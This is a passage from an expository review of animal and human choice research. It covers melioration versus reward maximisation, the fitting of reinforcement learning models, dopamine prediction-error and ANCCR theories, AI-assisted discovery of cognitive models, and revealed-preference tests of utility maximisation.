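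Laboratory experiments usually pair an interval schedule with a ratio schedule. To maximise reward, the animal should work mostly on the ratio key and visit the interval key only to collect what has become available. Prelec's example has this structure, and matching there earned a third less than the best policy. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) report in *Utility Maximization and Melioration* that rats and pigeons in about half a dozen such experiments typically lost between a quarter and a third of the available rewards.

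In one of these experiments, each key made food available on a timer, but one timer ran only while the pigeon was using its key. The other ran all the time, so the pigeon needed to visit that key only occasionally. At the start of a new condition, two pigeons spent a quarter or less of their time on the key with the constantly running timer and got food at close to the maximum rate. Over several weeks of daily sessions, they spent more and more time on that key, and by the end they were getting over a third less food. Across the whole experiment, the pigeons would have got more food by choosing at random.

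One group of researchers found that pigeons on two linked ratio schedules fell between the two predictions, spending too much time on one key to maximise but not enough to meliorate fully. The reason is disputed. Outside the laboratory, the pied wagtail, a small bird that feeds around Oxford, has a food supply that works much like these schedules, and it spends too long at the source that needs only occasional visits.

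### Vaughan's pigeons

In *Melioration, Matching, and Maximization*, Vaughan (1981) set the rates of reward on two keys according to how a pigeon had divided its time between them in the previous period. In the first condition, all the theories predicted that the bird would spend between 12.5% and 25% of its time on the right key.

Vaughan then changed the payoffs so that the right key became locally richer. Melioration now predicted that the pigeons would shift to spending between 0.75 and 0.875 of their time on the right key. They moved towards it, even though this lowered their overall rate of food. They could have maximised by keeping their existing policy, without having to discover a better one.

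Vaughan did not show that the effect could be reversed repeatedly or report how choices changed within a session. Bland, Cowie and colleagues did both in *Melioration revisited* (2018). They alternated the local payoffs several times, and most of their pigeons followed each change. Within sessions, birds that could tell the two local rates apart spent more time on the richer key even when this reduced their total reward. The replication makes it unlikely that Vaughan's result was an accident of his birds or of the order of conditions, though not every pigeon followed the changes.

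### Which short-sighted rule?

Vaughan's result also fits a rule with an even shorter time horizon, momentary or "molecular" maximising, in which the animal makes whichever response is most likely to be rewarded at that moment, as in the strict alternation in Prelec's example. Alan Silberberg and John Ziriax (1985) ran Vaughan's procedure with his four-minute periods and with six-second periods. The four-minute periods gave results like Vaughan's. With the six-second periods, the choices fitted molecular maximising and contradicted melioration. Simulated birds that followed the molecular rule behaved like the real birds in both cases, and Silberberg and Ziriax concluded that this rule fits choice on Vaughan's procedure best.

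This is a serious objection to melioration as the mechanism, but it doesn't support the claim that pigeons maximise return. A molecular maximiser ignores everything after the next response, so it also falls into Vaughan's trap.

Melioration is hard to test against its rivals partly because the theory is incomplete. *The active time model of concurrent choice* points out that it doesn't specify the period over which an animal calculates its local rates. That model's simulations used windows of 15, 30 and 60 time units.

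Gallistel, in *Deconstructing the Law of Effect*, argues that melioration fails whatever window is chosen. A meliorating animal has to try a division of its time, compare the returns, adjust a little and compare again, which takes many visits to each option. He and his colleagues let rats hold down two levers for electrical stimulation of the brain, on paired interval schedules that changed without warning in the middle of a session. The rats often moved from one stable division to a very different one in fewer than five rounds of visits, and sometimes in one. Gallistel concludes that matching is a fixed policy in which a rat sets the length of its visits to each lever according to its estimates of the income available, and that learning changes only those estimates.

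He also found that an animal's chance of leaving an option stays the same throughout a visit. This is hard to reconcile with molecular maximising. The longer the animal stays, the more likely it is that a reward is waiting at the other option, so a molecular maximiser should become more likely to leave.

Matching loses almost no reward on paired interval schedules, so Gallistel's experiments with rats can show how animals match but not how much reward they would give up to do so. The rats also adjusted much more abruptly than the fruit flies, so the two species may well match by different mechanisms.

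### People at the money machine

The earliest experiment to test melioration against maximising in people varied how long they had to wait after each choice. Seventeen volunteers earned two cents for each press of either of two keys, and had ten minutes to press as often as they could. The wait after key 1 was always two seconds shorter than the wait after key 2, but both waits grew with the share of key 1 among the last ten presses. Someone who always pressed key 1 therefore waited six seconds each time, compared with four seconds for someone who always pressed key 2. Choosing key 1 instead of key 2 saved two seconds immediately but added 0.4 seconds to each of ten waits, or four seconds in all.

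None of the 17 subjects maximised reward. All but one pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and more than 40% of them pressed it at least nine times in ten, which is close to the worst possible strategy. Some came back for several sessions, and Herrnstein saw no systematic change in their choices.

Herrnstein and colleagues followed this with six procedures to test what moves people towards or away from the maximum. (One colleague was the economist George Loewenstein, not the neuroscientist Yonatan Loewenstein of the covariance rule.) Volunteers operated an on-screen "money machine" by choosing between two hoppers. Each choice released a coin, but the coin's value, or the time it took to fall, depended on the person's recent choices. In a typical procedure, someone who always maximised earned about 50% more than someone who always meliorated.

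They scored each person on an index:

maximisation index = 1 − |best share − actual share| / |best share − meliorating share|

A perfect maximiser scores 1 and a perfect meliorator scores 0. In the first procedure, the best policy was to choose the right hopper 86% of the time, and melioration led to about 20%, so someone who chose it 53% of the time scored 0.5. The scores below are group averages from the later part of each session.

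| Procedure | Maximisation index |
|---|---|
| Coin value depends on the last 6 choices | 0.81 |
| Coin value depends on the last 20 choices | 0.67 |
| One hopper always better by a fixed amount, coin value varies | 0.69 |
| One hopper always better by a fixed amount, falling time varies | 0.22 |
| Falling time varies, depends on the last 3 choices | 0.54 |
| Falling time varies, no hint | 0.14 |
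| Falling time varies, vague hint | 0.27 |
| Falling time varies, strong hint | 0.60 |

People came closer to the maximum when payoffs depended on fewer past choices, presumably because they could see the effect of a choice sooner. But even when only the last three choices counted, about 15 seconds of history, they got only about halfway to the maximum.

Whether the choices affected money or time made a larger difference. People could read a coin's value as a number on the screen, but they had to judge for themselves how long it took to fall. Waiting is also unpleasant while it happens, whereas they could spend the money only after the session.

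To test whether impatience was responsible, Herrnstein and colleagues ran a version in which each falling coin was a loss. The best policy was then to choose the faster coin each time, because this made coins fall as slowly as possible overall, so impatience would have helped. People did slightly better when losing coins than when earning them, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Impatience may therefore explain a small part of melioration, but most of it looks like a failure to notice or use the effect of past choices.

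Failure to maximise is not always due to melioration. In some procedures, one hopper's advantage shrank as people's choices approached the share that melioration predicts. In those procedures, people on average chose each hopper about half the time, and some may have been choosing at random.

Practice helped in the first procedure but made people's choices worse in some of the others. When falling time varied, people moved towards melioration during their first session. The group given only the vague hint, that repeated choices might affect the speed of payment, chose the worse option 58% of the time at first and 73% by the end.

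The strong hint told people which dispenser sped up both payoffs and which slowed both down. Only three of the 12 people who received it came close to maximising, and two still meliorated. Some of those given hints could state a sensible rule afterwards, although they had broken it on more than a quarter of their later choices. When asked why they had ignored the hint, some said they hadn't believed it, or that their own results had led them to doubt it. Their doubt makes sense, because each comparison of the two dispensers seemed to contradict the hint.

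Herrnstein and colleagues summarise such results with a weight, between 0 and 1, that the chooser gives to the effect of present choices on later payoffs. This effect is the payoff term in Sakai and Fukai's equation. The weight is 0 for a meliorator and 1 for a maximiser. It clearly changes with the situation, so it is too general to say either that people maximise or that they meliorate.

### Can melioration be the best policy?

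Defenders of rational choice often told Herrnstein that his tasks were too complicated to reveal people's tendency to maximise. He answered that few everyday decisions are simpler, so if such tasks could suppress the tendency, it must be fragile. Sims, Neth and colleagues, in *Melioration as Rational Choice* (2013), made the objection much more precise by calculating what a person could have learned from the evidence.

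Their task had two buttons, labelled only Left and Right. One was the patient choice and the other the tempting one.

 If *n* of the last ten choices were patient, the chances of a two-cent reward were:

patient button: (2/3) × n/10

tempting button: 1/3 + (2/3) × n/10

The tempting button's chance of paying is always about 33 percentage points higher than the patient button's. But someone who always chooses the tempting button gets a reward a third of the time and earns $5.33 over 800 choices, while someone who always chooses the patient one gets a reward two-thirds of the time and earns $10.67. On average, twelve students chose the patient button 46% of the time and earned $7.72. Seven of them clearly favoured the tempting button and three the patient one.

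Sakai and Fukai had shown that a learner with the right state can reach the maximum, but not how it would find that state. Sims and colleagues built an ideal learner to see how hard this is. It has to infer how many past choices matter, and starts by treating every number from 0 to 10 as equally likely. It also has to infer which histories are equivalent. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices but only 11 different states, because only the number of patient choices matters. Finally, it has to estimate each button's chance of giving a reward in each state. It updates all these estimates by Bayes' rule.

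They gave this learner each student's choices and rewards. For about half the students, after 400 choices, it would have ranked always choosing the tempting button as the best policy and always choosing the patient one as the worst. The students also seemed to respond to their evidence. For most of the session, there was a correlation of between 0.5 and 0.9 between how strongly a student's evidence favoured the patient button and how often the student then chose it.

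A student's evidence depends on their earlier choices, so Sims and colleagues also let the learner make its own choices. It too came to favour the tempting button, even though it was trying to maximise its long-run reward. If it chose at random in order to learn, it needed more than 20,000 choices to discover that the patient button gave more reward in the long run. A person would need close to 24 hours in the laboratory to make that many choices. Choosing the patient button three-quarters of the time didn't help, because the occasional tempting choice was then nearly always rewarded.

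Repeating the previous choice three-quarters of the time did help. Long runs of one button exposed the learner to the results of each policy, so it could learn the payoffs in roughly as many choices as the students had. But nothing in the task suggests exploring this way. The result also suggests another explanation for a finding that impulsive people meliorate more. They may care as much as anyone about later rewards but switch buttons more often, and so see less useful evidence.

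The calculation depends on what the learner believes at the start. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that a person who assumed that only the number of patient choices mattered could learn faster. They also acknowledge that they did not work out the best way to explore. The experimenters had told the students that they could win between about $5 and $11, which the learner apparently did not know, so a student on course for $7 had reason to suspect that a better policy existed.

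The reply is also weaker for some of the other experiments. The simulations used random rewards, which take many trials to average out, whereas every choice at the money machine paid and the falling times followed a fixed rule. Ten choices of one hopper followed by ten of the other would have revealed the difference in under two minutes. The pigeons that lost a third of their food started close to the best policy and moved away from it over several weeks, which is harder to explain by uncertainty than a failure to find the best policy in the first place.

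So melioration alone doesn't show that someone is irrational. An experimenter also has to show that the person had enough evidence to know better, and the strong-hint group comes closest to meeting that condition. But people can be rational in this sense without maximising reward. The students earned about $3 less than the best policy would have, and a model that predicted maximal return would have predicted their choices badly. Their behaviour looked like maximisation only given a set of beliefs that the modellers had to supply, and different starting beliefs would have made different behaviour rational.

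Sims and colleagues don't extend their defence to smokers, many of whom know what cigarettes will do to them and smoke anyway.

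## Fitting reinforcement learning models to behaviour and brain signals

Sims and colleagues asked what a perfect learner would have concluded from each student's evidence. More often, researchers look for the learning rule that best predicts the choices people made, and most of the candidate rules come from reinforcement learning. Several recent studies give reasons to be careful about concluding from a good fit that the brain uses that rule.

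### Testing a model on choices

A learning model gives a probability for every choice, based on the choices and rewards that came before it. For a Q-learner in the box with two levers, the probability depends on its step size and on β, the strength of its preference for the higher estimate. For any step size and β, a researcher can calculate the probability the model gave to each choice a person made. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood. If the model gave 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 to three choices, the likelihood is 0.24. Fitting the model means searching for the step size and β that make the likelihood as high as possible.

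Adding a parameter never lowers the best likelihood, and it may raise it merely by capturing noise. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) therefore includes a penalty:

AIC = 2 × number of parameters − 2 × log-likelihood

Lower AIC values are better. An extra parameter lowers the AIC only if it makes the observed choices more than about 2.7 times as probable. Researchers can instead fit the model to some of the choices and test how well it predicts the rest.

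The AIC ranks only the models included in the comparison, and the best of them may still be bad. So researchers also simulate choices from the fitted model in the same task and check whether these show the pattern that needs explaining, such as matching or repeated mistakes. They should also check that the comparison can distinguish between the models. To do this, they generate artificial data from each model, fit every model to each dataset, and count how often the model that generated the data has the best AIC. If model B often scores best on data generated by model A, then a better score for B on real data gives little reason to prefer it to A.

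### Why a good fit is not enough

In simple tasks, different mechanisms can produce nearly the same choices. With a step size of 1, a value estimate always equals the last reward, so someone who just remembers what each lever gave last time will look like a value learner with a very high step size. Similarly, if someone tends to repeat choices whatever the result, a model without such a tendency may fit this person as a learner who learns more from rewards than from their absence.

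Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, tested whether fitted parameters measure anything stable. They gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session and fitted a reinforcement learning model to each task. The average step size after a reward was 0.07 in one task, 0.22 in another and 0.77 in the third. Some difference makes sense, because the better option kept switching in the task with the highest step size, so old rewards were a poor guide. But they also found no evidence that people's step sizes carried over between tasks, and some changed with age in opposite directions. The randomness of people's choices carried over better, but still imperfectly.

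"Step size" seems to have meant different things in different tasks, even though the models had passed the usual checks.

### People who repeat their mistakes

In that task, people see one picture at a time, for example of an animal, and learn by trial and error which of three keys goes with it. Each set has two to six pictures. Working memory, the ability to hold a few things in mind for a short time, works well with two pictures and badly with six. A Q-learner's table has separate entries for each picture, so the size of the set would not affect its learning.

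In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) analysed seven datasets from this task, covering 594 people, including children, older adults and patients with schizophrenia. People learned small sets almost perfectly and large sets gradually. Earlier models explained this by combining a fast but forgetful memory with a slow value learner that matters more as memory fills up.

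Collins looked for a sign of the value learner in people's errors. Each picture had two wrong keys, so for every error she compared how often the person had already made that error with that picture and how often they had made the other one. Anyone who learns from being wrong should have made the chosen error less often in the past. With small sets, people clearly had. With six pictures, the difference seemed to vanish in four of the five datasets that had sets of that size. In two datasets it even reversed late in learning, so that people were mostly repeating their own earlier mistakes. Random choice can't explain this, because enough randomness to hide the difference would also have made people much less accurate than they were.

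Every mixture of memory and value learning that Collins tried predicted a large difference even with six pictures. This was true even when the value learner ignored negative feedback completely, because memory still helps people avoid some of their past errors. To cancel that effect, the slow process has to make people more likely to repeat those errors.

Collins therefore tried models in which the slow process counts "incorrect" as worth more than 0. The best one gave it a value of 1, the same as "correct". The two update rules for the key that the person pressed are then:

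value learner: new strength = old strength + step size × (reward − old strength)

habit: new strength = old strength + step size × (1 − old strength)

Suppose the person presses a wrong key whose strength is 0.33, and the step size is 0.1. The value learner lowers the strength to 0.30, while the habit raises it to 0.40. The habit's step may be smaller after an error than after a success, but it always raises the strength. The habit tracks how often the person has pressed each key for each picture, whether or not the key was right.

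The mixture of memory and habit had the best average AIC in all six datasets with truthful feedback, and it was the best model for more people than any other. In simulation, it also reproduced the repeated errors. In the seventh dataset, the correct key produced positive feedback only 92% or 77% of the time. The mixture was again the best model, even though misleading feedback ought to favour a process that averages rewards over many trials.

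Collins also checked whether the models could be told apart. The results led her to use the AIC, because a common alternative that penalises complexity more heavily tended to choose models that were too simple.

### How a habit can look like value learning

In simulations of a task with two options, Collins found that a habit that ignores outcomes did no better than chance on its own, however good the better option was. Memory alone isn't enough either, except when there is very little to remember. But when the habit and memory shared control, the habit came to favour the better option, and did so more strongly when that option was rewarded more often, much as a value learner would.

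A simplified version shows why. Suppose memory makes half the choices and picks the better lever 80% of the time. The habit makes the other half and picks each lever in proportion to how often the agent has pulled it in the past. The habit starts at 50%, so the better lever gets 65% of all pulls. The habit then drifts towards 65%, which raises the overall share to 72.5%, and so on until the habit, by copying past choices and without ever using a reward, also picks the better lever 80% of the time.

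The mixture therefore behaves as if it contained a value learner, although neither part is one. Tasks with only two options can't easily distinguish the mixture from a real value learner, because a person who avoids the one wrong answer must choose the right one. This is a problem for the many studies that have used such tasks to measure value learning, and it is why Collins needed a task with two wrong answers.

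Collins's conclusion is about reinforcement learning in which slowly changing value estimates drive choice. The mixture of memory and habit still learns from reward by trial and error, so it is a reinforcement learner in the broad sense that computer scientists use. Collins also leaves room for value learning that these experiments didn't bring out. Adding value learning to the model of memory and habit worsened its AIC, but the larger model could reproduce the pattern of errors. Truthful feedback may discourage value learning, but she doubts it, because people supposedly can't turn that process off at will and the dataset with misleading feedback gave a similar result.

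### Cognitive models written by AI

Collins arrived at her model by thinking of an alternative others had overlooked. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*. In their system, DataDIVER, a language model edits short programs that predict a subject's next choice, and the programs that predict best become the starting point for further edits. A second stage simplifies the programs while keeping their accuracy at or above a fixed level.

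They applied it to two datasets from rats and one each from people, monkeys and fruit flies, and tested the programs on subjects that the system had not used. They scored each program by the typical probability it gave to the choice the subject made. (For the three choices in the earlier example, the score would be 0.62, the cube root of 0.24.) The best programs beat the best handmade model on every dataset, by 5.8 percentage points for people and by 0.5 to 1.4 points for the animals. Overall, these programs did as well as neural networks, which usually predict such data best but are hard to interpret, though the networks were 0.9 points ahead on the human data.

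These top programs were long and repetitive, and about 13 times as complex as the handmade models on a standard measure. The simplest programs were less complex than the handmade models. Of all 58 programs, simple and complex, 54 predicted significantly better than the handmade model for their dataset.

The people in this study chose repeatedly among four keys, each of which gave between 1 and 100 points. At first, the programs seemed to update the value of the chosen key gradually. But when the researchers simplified this step, they found the latest reward could overwrite the old value, as in memory. The values of the other three keys drifted towards the average of recent rewards.

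This predicts that a high reward on the last trial should encourage people to repeat their choice, while high rewards before that should encourage them to switch. Suppose a key gives 90 points and then, on the next press, 40. The 40 replaces the 90 as the key's value, but the 90 has already raised the average towards which the other keys drift. Standard value learning predicts instead that all recent rewards from a key encourage repeating. Kasenberg and colleagues went back to the data and found the first pattern, with the last reward encouraging repeating and earlier ones encouraging switching.

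Some programs also included a tendency to repeat choices, which could reset to zero after a single switch. These programs predicted that, beyond a certain point, the longer someone had kept pressing one key before leaving it, the less likely they were to go back. This prediction was correct too. Finding patterns that nobody had looked for is better evidence for a model than a high likelihood, although Kasenberg and colleagues rightly treat the programs as hypotheses that need new experiments.

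The result for people supports Collins, using a different task and method, but it doesn't extend to every species. The fruit-fly programs kept a fairly standard rule that learns from prediction errors, though its step size changed over time. In one of the rat tasks, the programs used predictions of each action's outcome, and removing their simpler, model-free values usually made little or no difference.

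The monkey programs bear more directly on whether there is a single quantity to maximise. Monkeys like to try new pictures, and earlier models explained this by adding a bonus to each new picture's expected reward. A monkey would then be maximising the sum. But the bonus had to fade as fast as the monkey learned about reward, and these models underestimated how strongly monkeys sought new pictures at first. Eight of the nine programs kept novelty and reward as separate quantities. The two could still be added at the moment of choice, but they no longer behave like one kind of value.

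### Dopamine as a prediction error

Much of the case for reinforcement learning in the brain comes from dopamine, a chemical that some nerve cells in the midbrain release. According to Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, the activity of these cells is strikingly similar to a quantity in temporal-difference learning, a method that updates value estimates from one moment to the next:

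prediction error = reward + γ × value of next state − value of current state

Suppose a tone always comes shortly before a drop of water worth 1, and γ is close to 1. At first the learner does not associate the tone with water, so the error is 0 at the tone and 1 at the water. After learning, the error is about 1 at the tone, because the tone is unexpected and predicts the water. The error at the water is then 0, because the water is expected. If the water does not come, the error is −1. Dopamine cells likewise respond to the reward at first and to the cue later, and their activity dips when an expected reward does not arrive.

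If brain signals correspond exactly to prediction errors, brains have what a learner needs to approach the highest return, but that would not be enough to make animals maximisers. Sakai and Fukai's actor-critic also learned from prediction errors, and it settled into matching rather than maximising when its states left out relevant history.

### Learning what causes reward

A rival theory has animals learn backwards from rewards. Whenever a reward arrives, the animal updates its estimate of how often a particular cue comes before that reward. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely the cue is to lead to reward:

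P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The probability that a cue came before a reward can be very different from the probability that a reward follows the cue. If a tone precedes every reward but only one tone in ten leads to a reward, the first is 100% and the second is 10%. In the theory of adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), dopamine controls whether the animal learns a cause for the current event.

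Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, tested the two theories by giving mice free water. The mice first learned that an odour led to water 75% of the time. One group then began to receive extra water without warning, and another received the same amount of extra water after a new odour. In both groups, the first odour now preceded only half of the rewards, so a backward measure of its predictive power fell by the same amount. But only the mice that got water without warning licked less after the first odour. Their dopamine response to it also fell much more than the other group's.

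Temporal-difference learning can explain the fall if the time between trials has a value of its own. Suppose free water raises the value of waiting from 0 to 0.3, while the odour's value is 0.75. The prediction error at the odour then drops from 0.75 to 0.45. But the model's predictions depend on which states the modeller assumes the mouse uses. A version that assumed mice can time the whole task perfectly predicted a fall in both groups. To rely less on such assumptions, Qian and colleagues trained neural networks with temporal-difference errors, and the networks developed states much like those in the team's best hand-built model.

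*Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, a 2026 reanalysis of contingency-degradation data, argues that a burst of dopamine helps to drive licking as well as learning. If so, a mouse may lick less without having learned a lower value.

The laboratory that proposed ANCCR has since produced two results that favour it. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) varied the time between pairings of a tone with sugar water. Mice took 94 pairings to learn when the pairings were a minute apart and 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart, so both groups needed about an hour and a half in total. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 pairings with the shorter gap and 3.6 with the longer one. The pattern held for gaps from 30 seconds to ten minutes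 and began to fail at an hour.

ANCCR links the step size to the time between rewards, which ordinary temporal-difference learning does not. It updates its estimate of P(cue before reward) only when a reward comes, but updates its estimates of the overall rates of cues and rewards all the time. For these estimates to cover the same stretch of the past, each reward has to cause a larger update when rewards are rare.

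Burke and colleagues compared the models by AIC. ANCCR scored 347.2 and standard temporal-difference learning 445.5, a large difference in ANCCR's favour. But a temporal-difference model with a step size proportional to the time between rewards scored 352.7. That difference of 5.5 makes ANCCR about 16 times as well supported, which is far from decisive. They object that nothing in temporal-difference learning explains why the step size should change in this way. That is a fair reason to prefer ANCCR, but it is a judgement about the quality of the explanation, which the likelihood doesn't measure.

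Their data on missing rewards are harder to explain with the standard account. When only half the tones led to sugar water, mice needed about as many tones to learn as before, and so half as many rewards. Dopamine began to respond to the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip at the missing reward appeared only after about 107. On the standard account, a missing reward should cause a negative prediction error as soon as the tone has gained value. Burke and colleagues accept that a modified model, in which animals learn the timing of the reward later, might explain the delay.

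Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) tested how mice forget (*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*). Two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar water half the time. The experimenters then withheld the sugar water after A until the mice stopped licking in response to it. Some mice heard only A during this phase. They relearned A within a few trials once its rewards returned, so they must have kept the memory. Other mice also heard B during this phase and still got rewards after it. These mice relearned A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. According to ANCCR, every reward that came without A had weakened the link from reward back to A.

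Some models based on prediction errors can explain this by supposing that mice infer a new situation when rewards stop and store a separate memory for it. To test this explanation, Jeong and colleagues ran a third group, which heard only unrewarded A for five days and then only B with its rewards. These mice's memory of A should already have been protected by the time the rewards for B began, but they still lost it. In another group, suppressing dopamine when the rewards for B arrived preserved the memory of A.

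Supporters of each theory now have results that they say the other can't explain. Temporal-difference learning is easier to reconcile with such results, because a modeller can add new states or a new rule for the step size, but each addition makes a good fit less informative. Both theories are about how mice learn, so confirming either would not settle whether a mouse aims at reward.

### A teaching signal without value

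Other dopamine signals seem to have little to do with reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a sound was high or low. In one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse moved, but rose less as the mouse came to make the same movement after the same sound. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change this signal. It matched an action prediction error, the gap between what the mouse did and what it was likely to do.

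When the experimenters triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice, the mice gradually became more likely to repeat that choice. This is close to Collins's habit, and it had the same weakness in a simulation, where a learner with only the action signal never learned the task. A learner with only the reward signal learned it, and one with both signals learned faster. If the reward-based part was allowed to fade once rewards had become predictable, the habit came to control choices. A similar shift occurred in real mice. Switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training but disrupted choices more and more once the mice were right about 65% of the time.

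Reward prediction errors seem to guide the habit at first in the mice, whereas working memory seems to guide it in Collins's human participants. In both cases, a well-trained individual can make rewarding choices through a process that no longer responds to reward. Such an individual will earn a high return while conditions stay the same, but will be slow to change its behaviour when they change.

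Dopamine also carries information about things with no reward value. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either was paired with reward. Dopamine tracked errors in predicting both the neutral cues and reward. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (2026) likewise reports responses that only partly reflect reward prediction error. The original account is too simple as a description of dopamine in general, though it may well be right about some dopamine signals.

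### Individuals behind the average

Even the right model can mislead if researchers report only its average or best result. In *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) argue that biologists who use reinforcement learning usually report only these and treat the variation between learners as noise. If half of a group always pulls the left lever and half always pulls the right, the average policy is to choose between the levers at random, which no member of the group does.

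Such differences can arise among learners that start out identical. A learner that gets a bad result from a good option may avoid that option from then on and never find out that the result was bad luck. Learners that follow Cross's rule can settle on different levers for a similar reason. Learners may also differ because they trade off two goals, such as speed and accuracy, in different ways, with no trade-off better than the rest. Describing only the single best policy would miss most of these differences.

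The criticism applies less to Collins, who fitted every person separately and reported how many people each model fitted best. It applies more to Kasenberg and colleagues' analysis of fly data, where each fly had only one session. Their programs therefore describe flies in aggregate, and an individual fly may have learned by a different rule.

Govoni and colleagues want to broaden reinforcement learning rather than abandon it, by modelling individual learners with their own histories, multiple goals and social surroundings. Eckstein and colleagues, whose fitted parameters were unstable, similarly call for systematic study of how tasks affect parameters. These replies are a reasonable defence of the framework, but because it can describe almost any learner, it can't be evidence that animals maximise reward. Only specific models within the framework make falsifiable predictions, and several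 of those predictions have failed.

Other defenders claim more for reinforcement learning. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a promising unified account of cooperation, trust and fairness, because it models individuals as pursuing long-term payoffs rather than copying successful neighbours. In one simulation from the review, two Q-learners choosing between cooperating and defecting cooperate most when they give weight to past experience and to later rewards. This shows how cooperation could arise among such learners, but not that people cooperate for that reason. The review also reports that imitation accounts for about 62% of strategic choices in behavioural experiments. To find out whether long-term learning explains the other 38%, researchers would have to fit a model of it to those choices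 and compare it with rival explanations such as habit.

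## Tests of whether choices fit a utility function, and what aggregates can hide

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observed that any fixed policy is optimal for some reward, so utility theory without restrictions can describe almost any behaviour. Economists make maximisation testable by requiring one utility function to explain many choices. If a shopper's utility depends only on the goods and stays the same from week to week, maximising it rules out some patterns of purchases.

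### Goals that no reward expresses

A Markov reward can depend on the current step but not on earlier ones. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no such reward can express certain goals, although the argument about fixed policies might suggest otherwise.

Take the earlier wish to pull each lever once, in either order. Suppose a robot has to do this in two rooms, with one pull in each, and the reward can depend on the room as well as the lever. Its designer then has four numbers to choose. But whatever the numbers are:

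return(left, right) + return(right, left) = return(left, left) + return(right, right)

The two acceptable policies together contain each of the four rewards once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, both unacceptable ones must have it too. The same problem arises for a robot that should always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. Abel and colleagues also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express.

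For a single policy, they found that a suitable reward exists, with only a minor exception. No reward can make a policy better than another that differs from it only in a situation the agent never reaches. So a robot can have a goal that no Markov reward expresses and still behave optimally for some Markov reward. For example, a robot that wants to pull each kind of lever once, in either order, might pull left and then right. Its behaviour is then optimal for a reward that favours that order.

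### Testing a shopper

Suppose a shopper spends £10 a week on apples and bread. In week 1 an apple costs £1 and a loaf £2, and in week 2 the prices are swapped.

| Basket | Apples | Loaves | Cost at week 1 prices | Cost at week 2 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought in week 1 | 2 | 4 | £10 | £8 |
| Bought in week 2 | 4 | 2 | £8 | £10 |

In week 1 she could have bought the second basket and had £2 left over, so a maximiser who always wants more food must prefer the first basket. In week 2 she could have bought the first basket and had £2 left over, but she chose the second. No utility function that rises with the amount of each good fits both choices. A trader could exploit her by buying each basket in the week it costs £8 and selling it to her in the week she pays £10 for it. If the prices kept alternating and the food stayed fresh, the trader would make £4 every two weeks.

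Economists generalise this to any number of goods and choices. Choosing a basket reveals a preference for it over every other basket the shopper could have afforded. If her choices reveal a preference for A over B and for B over C, they also reveal a preference for A over C, and so on along longer chains. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if her choices reveal a preference for A over B, then A cost at least as much as B when she bought B. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP exactly when they all maximise a single continuous, concave utility function that rises with every good.

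The theorem is useful because it holds in both directions. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that if a set of choices passes GARP, no further test of the same choices can show that they don't fit a utility function. But the function is not unique, and GARP places no limit on what the shopper may like.

Few people are perfectly consistent, so economists also measure how inconsistent they are. Suppose we count a basket as affordable only if it cost less than some fraction *e* of what the shopper spent. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is the largest *e*, up to 1, at which her choices no longer contradict each other. Each basket she passed over cost 80% of what she spent, so her CCEI is 0.8.

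Some tests are so easy that no one can fail them. If prices stay the same and the shopper's budget doubles, no two choices can contradict each other as long as she spends all her money. Even with the prices in the table, someone who picked each basket at random from those that cost exactly £10 would pass eight times in nine. A contradiction requires each week's basket to be affordable in the other week, and each has only a one in three chance of that. A useful test therefore needs many budgets that overlap as these two do, and a comparison with random choosers.

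### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, people divided points between a blue and a red account, which correspond to apples and bread, at an exchange rate that changed each round. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted.

The average CCEI was 0.881, against 0.659 for 25,000 simulated people who chose at random. None of the simulated people were fully consistent, but 22.8% of the real people were. Most people were clearly more consistent than chance, but 45.2% scored above 0.95, which is one proposed standard for being close enough to maximisation. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural threshold.

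The scores also seem to reflect something that matters outside the experiment. A one-standard-deviation higher score for the person managing a household's finances was associated with 15–19% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and several other differences.

However, a person can get a perfect score by following a poor rule. Someone who put every point in the blue account would score 1, even though the red account was just as likely to pay and offered more points in many rounds. To detect such behaviour, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts swapped, and recalculated the score. The average fell to 0.733. They also note that people may adopt a simple rule because a task is complicated, in which case their choices can be consistent without revealing what they prefer.

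### The as-if defence

Economists have long argued that utility theory can be useful even if nobody calculates utilities. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman wrote that we should judge a theory by its predictions. He gave the examples of an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion, and the leaves on a tree, which grow as if each were seeking the most sunlight.

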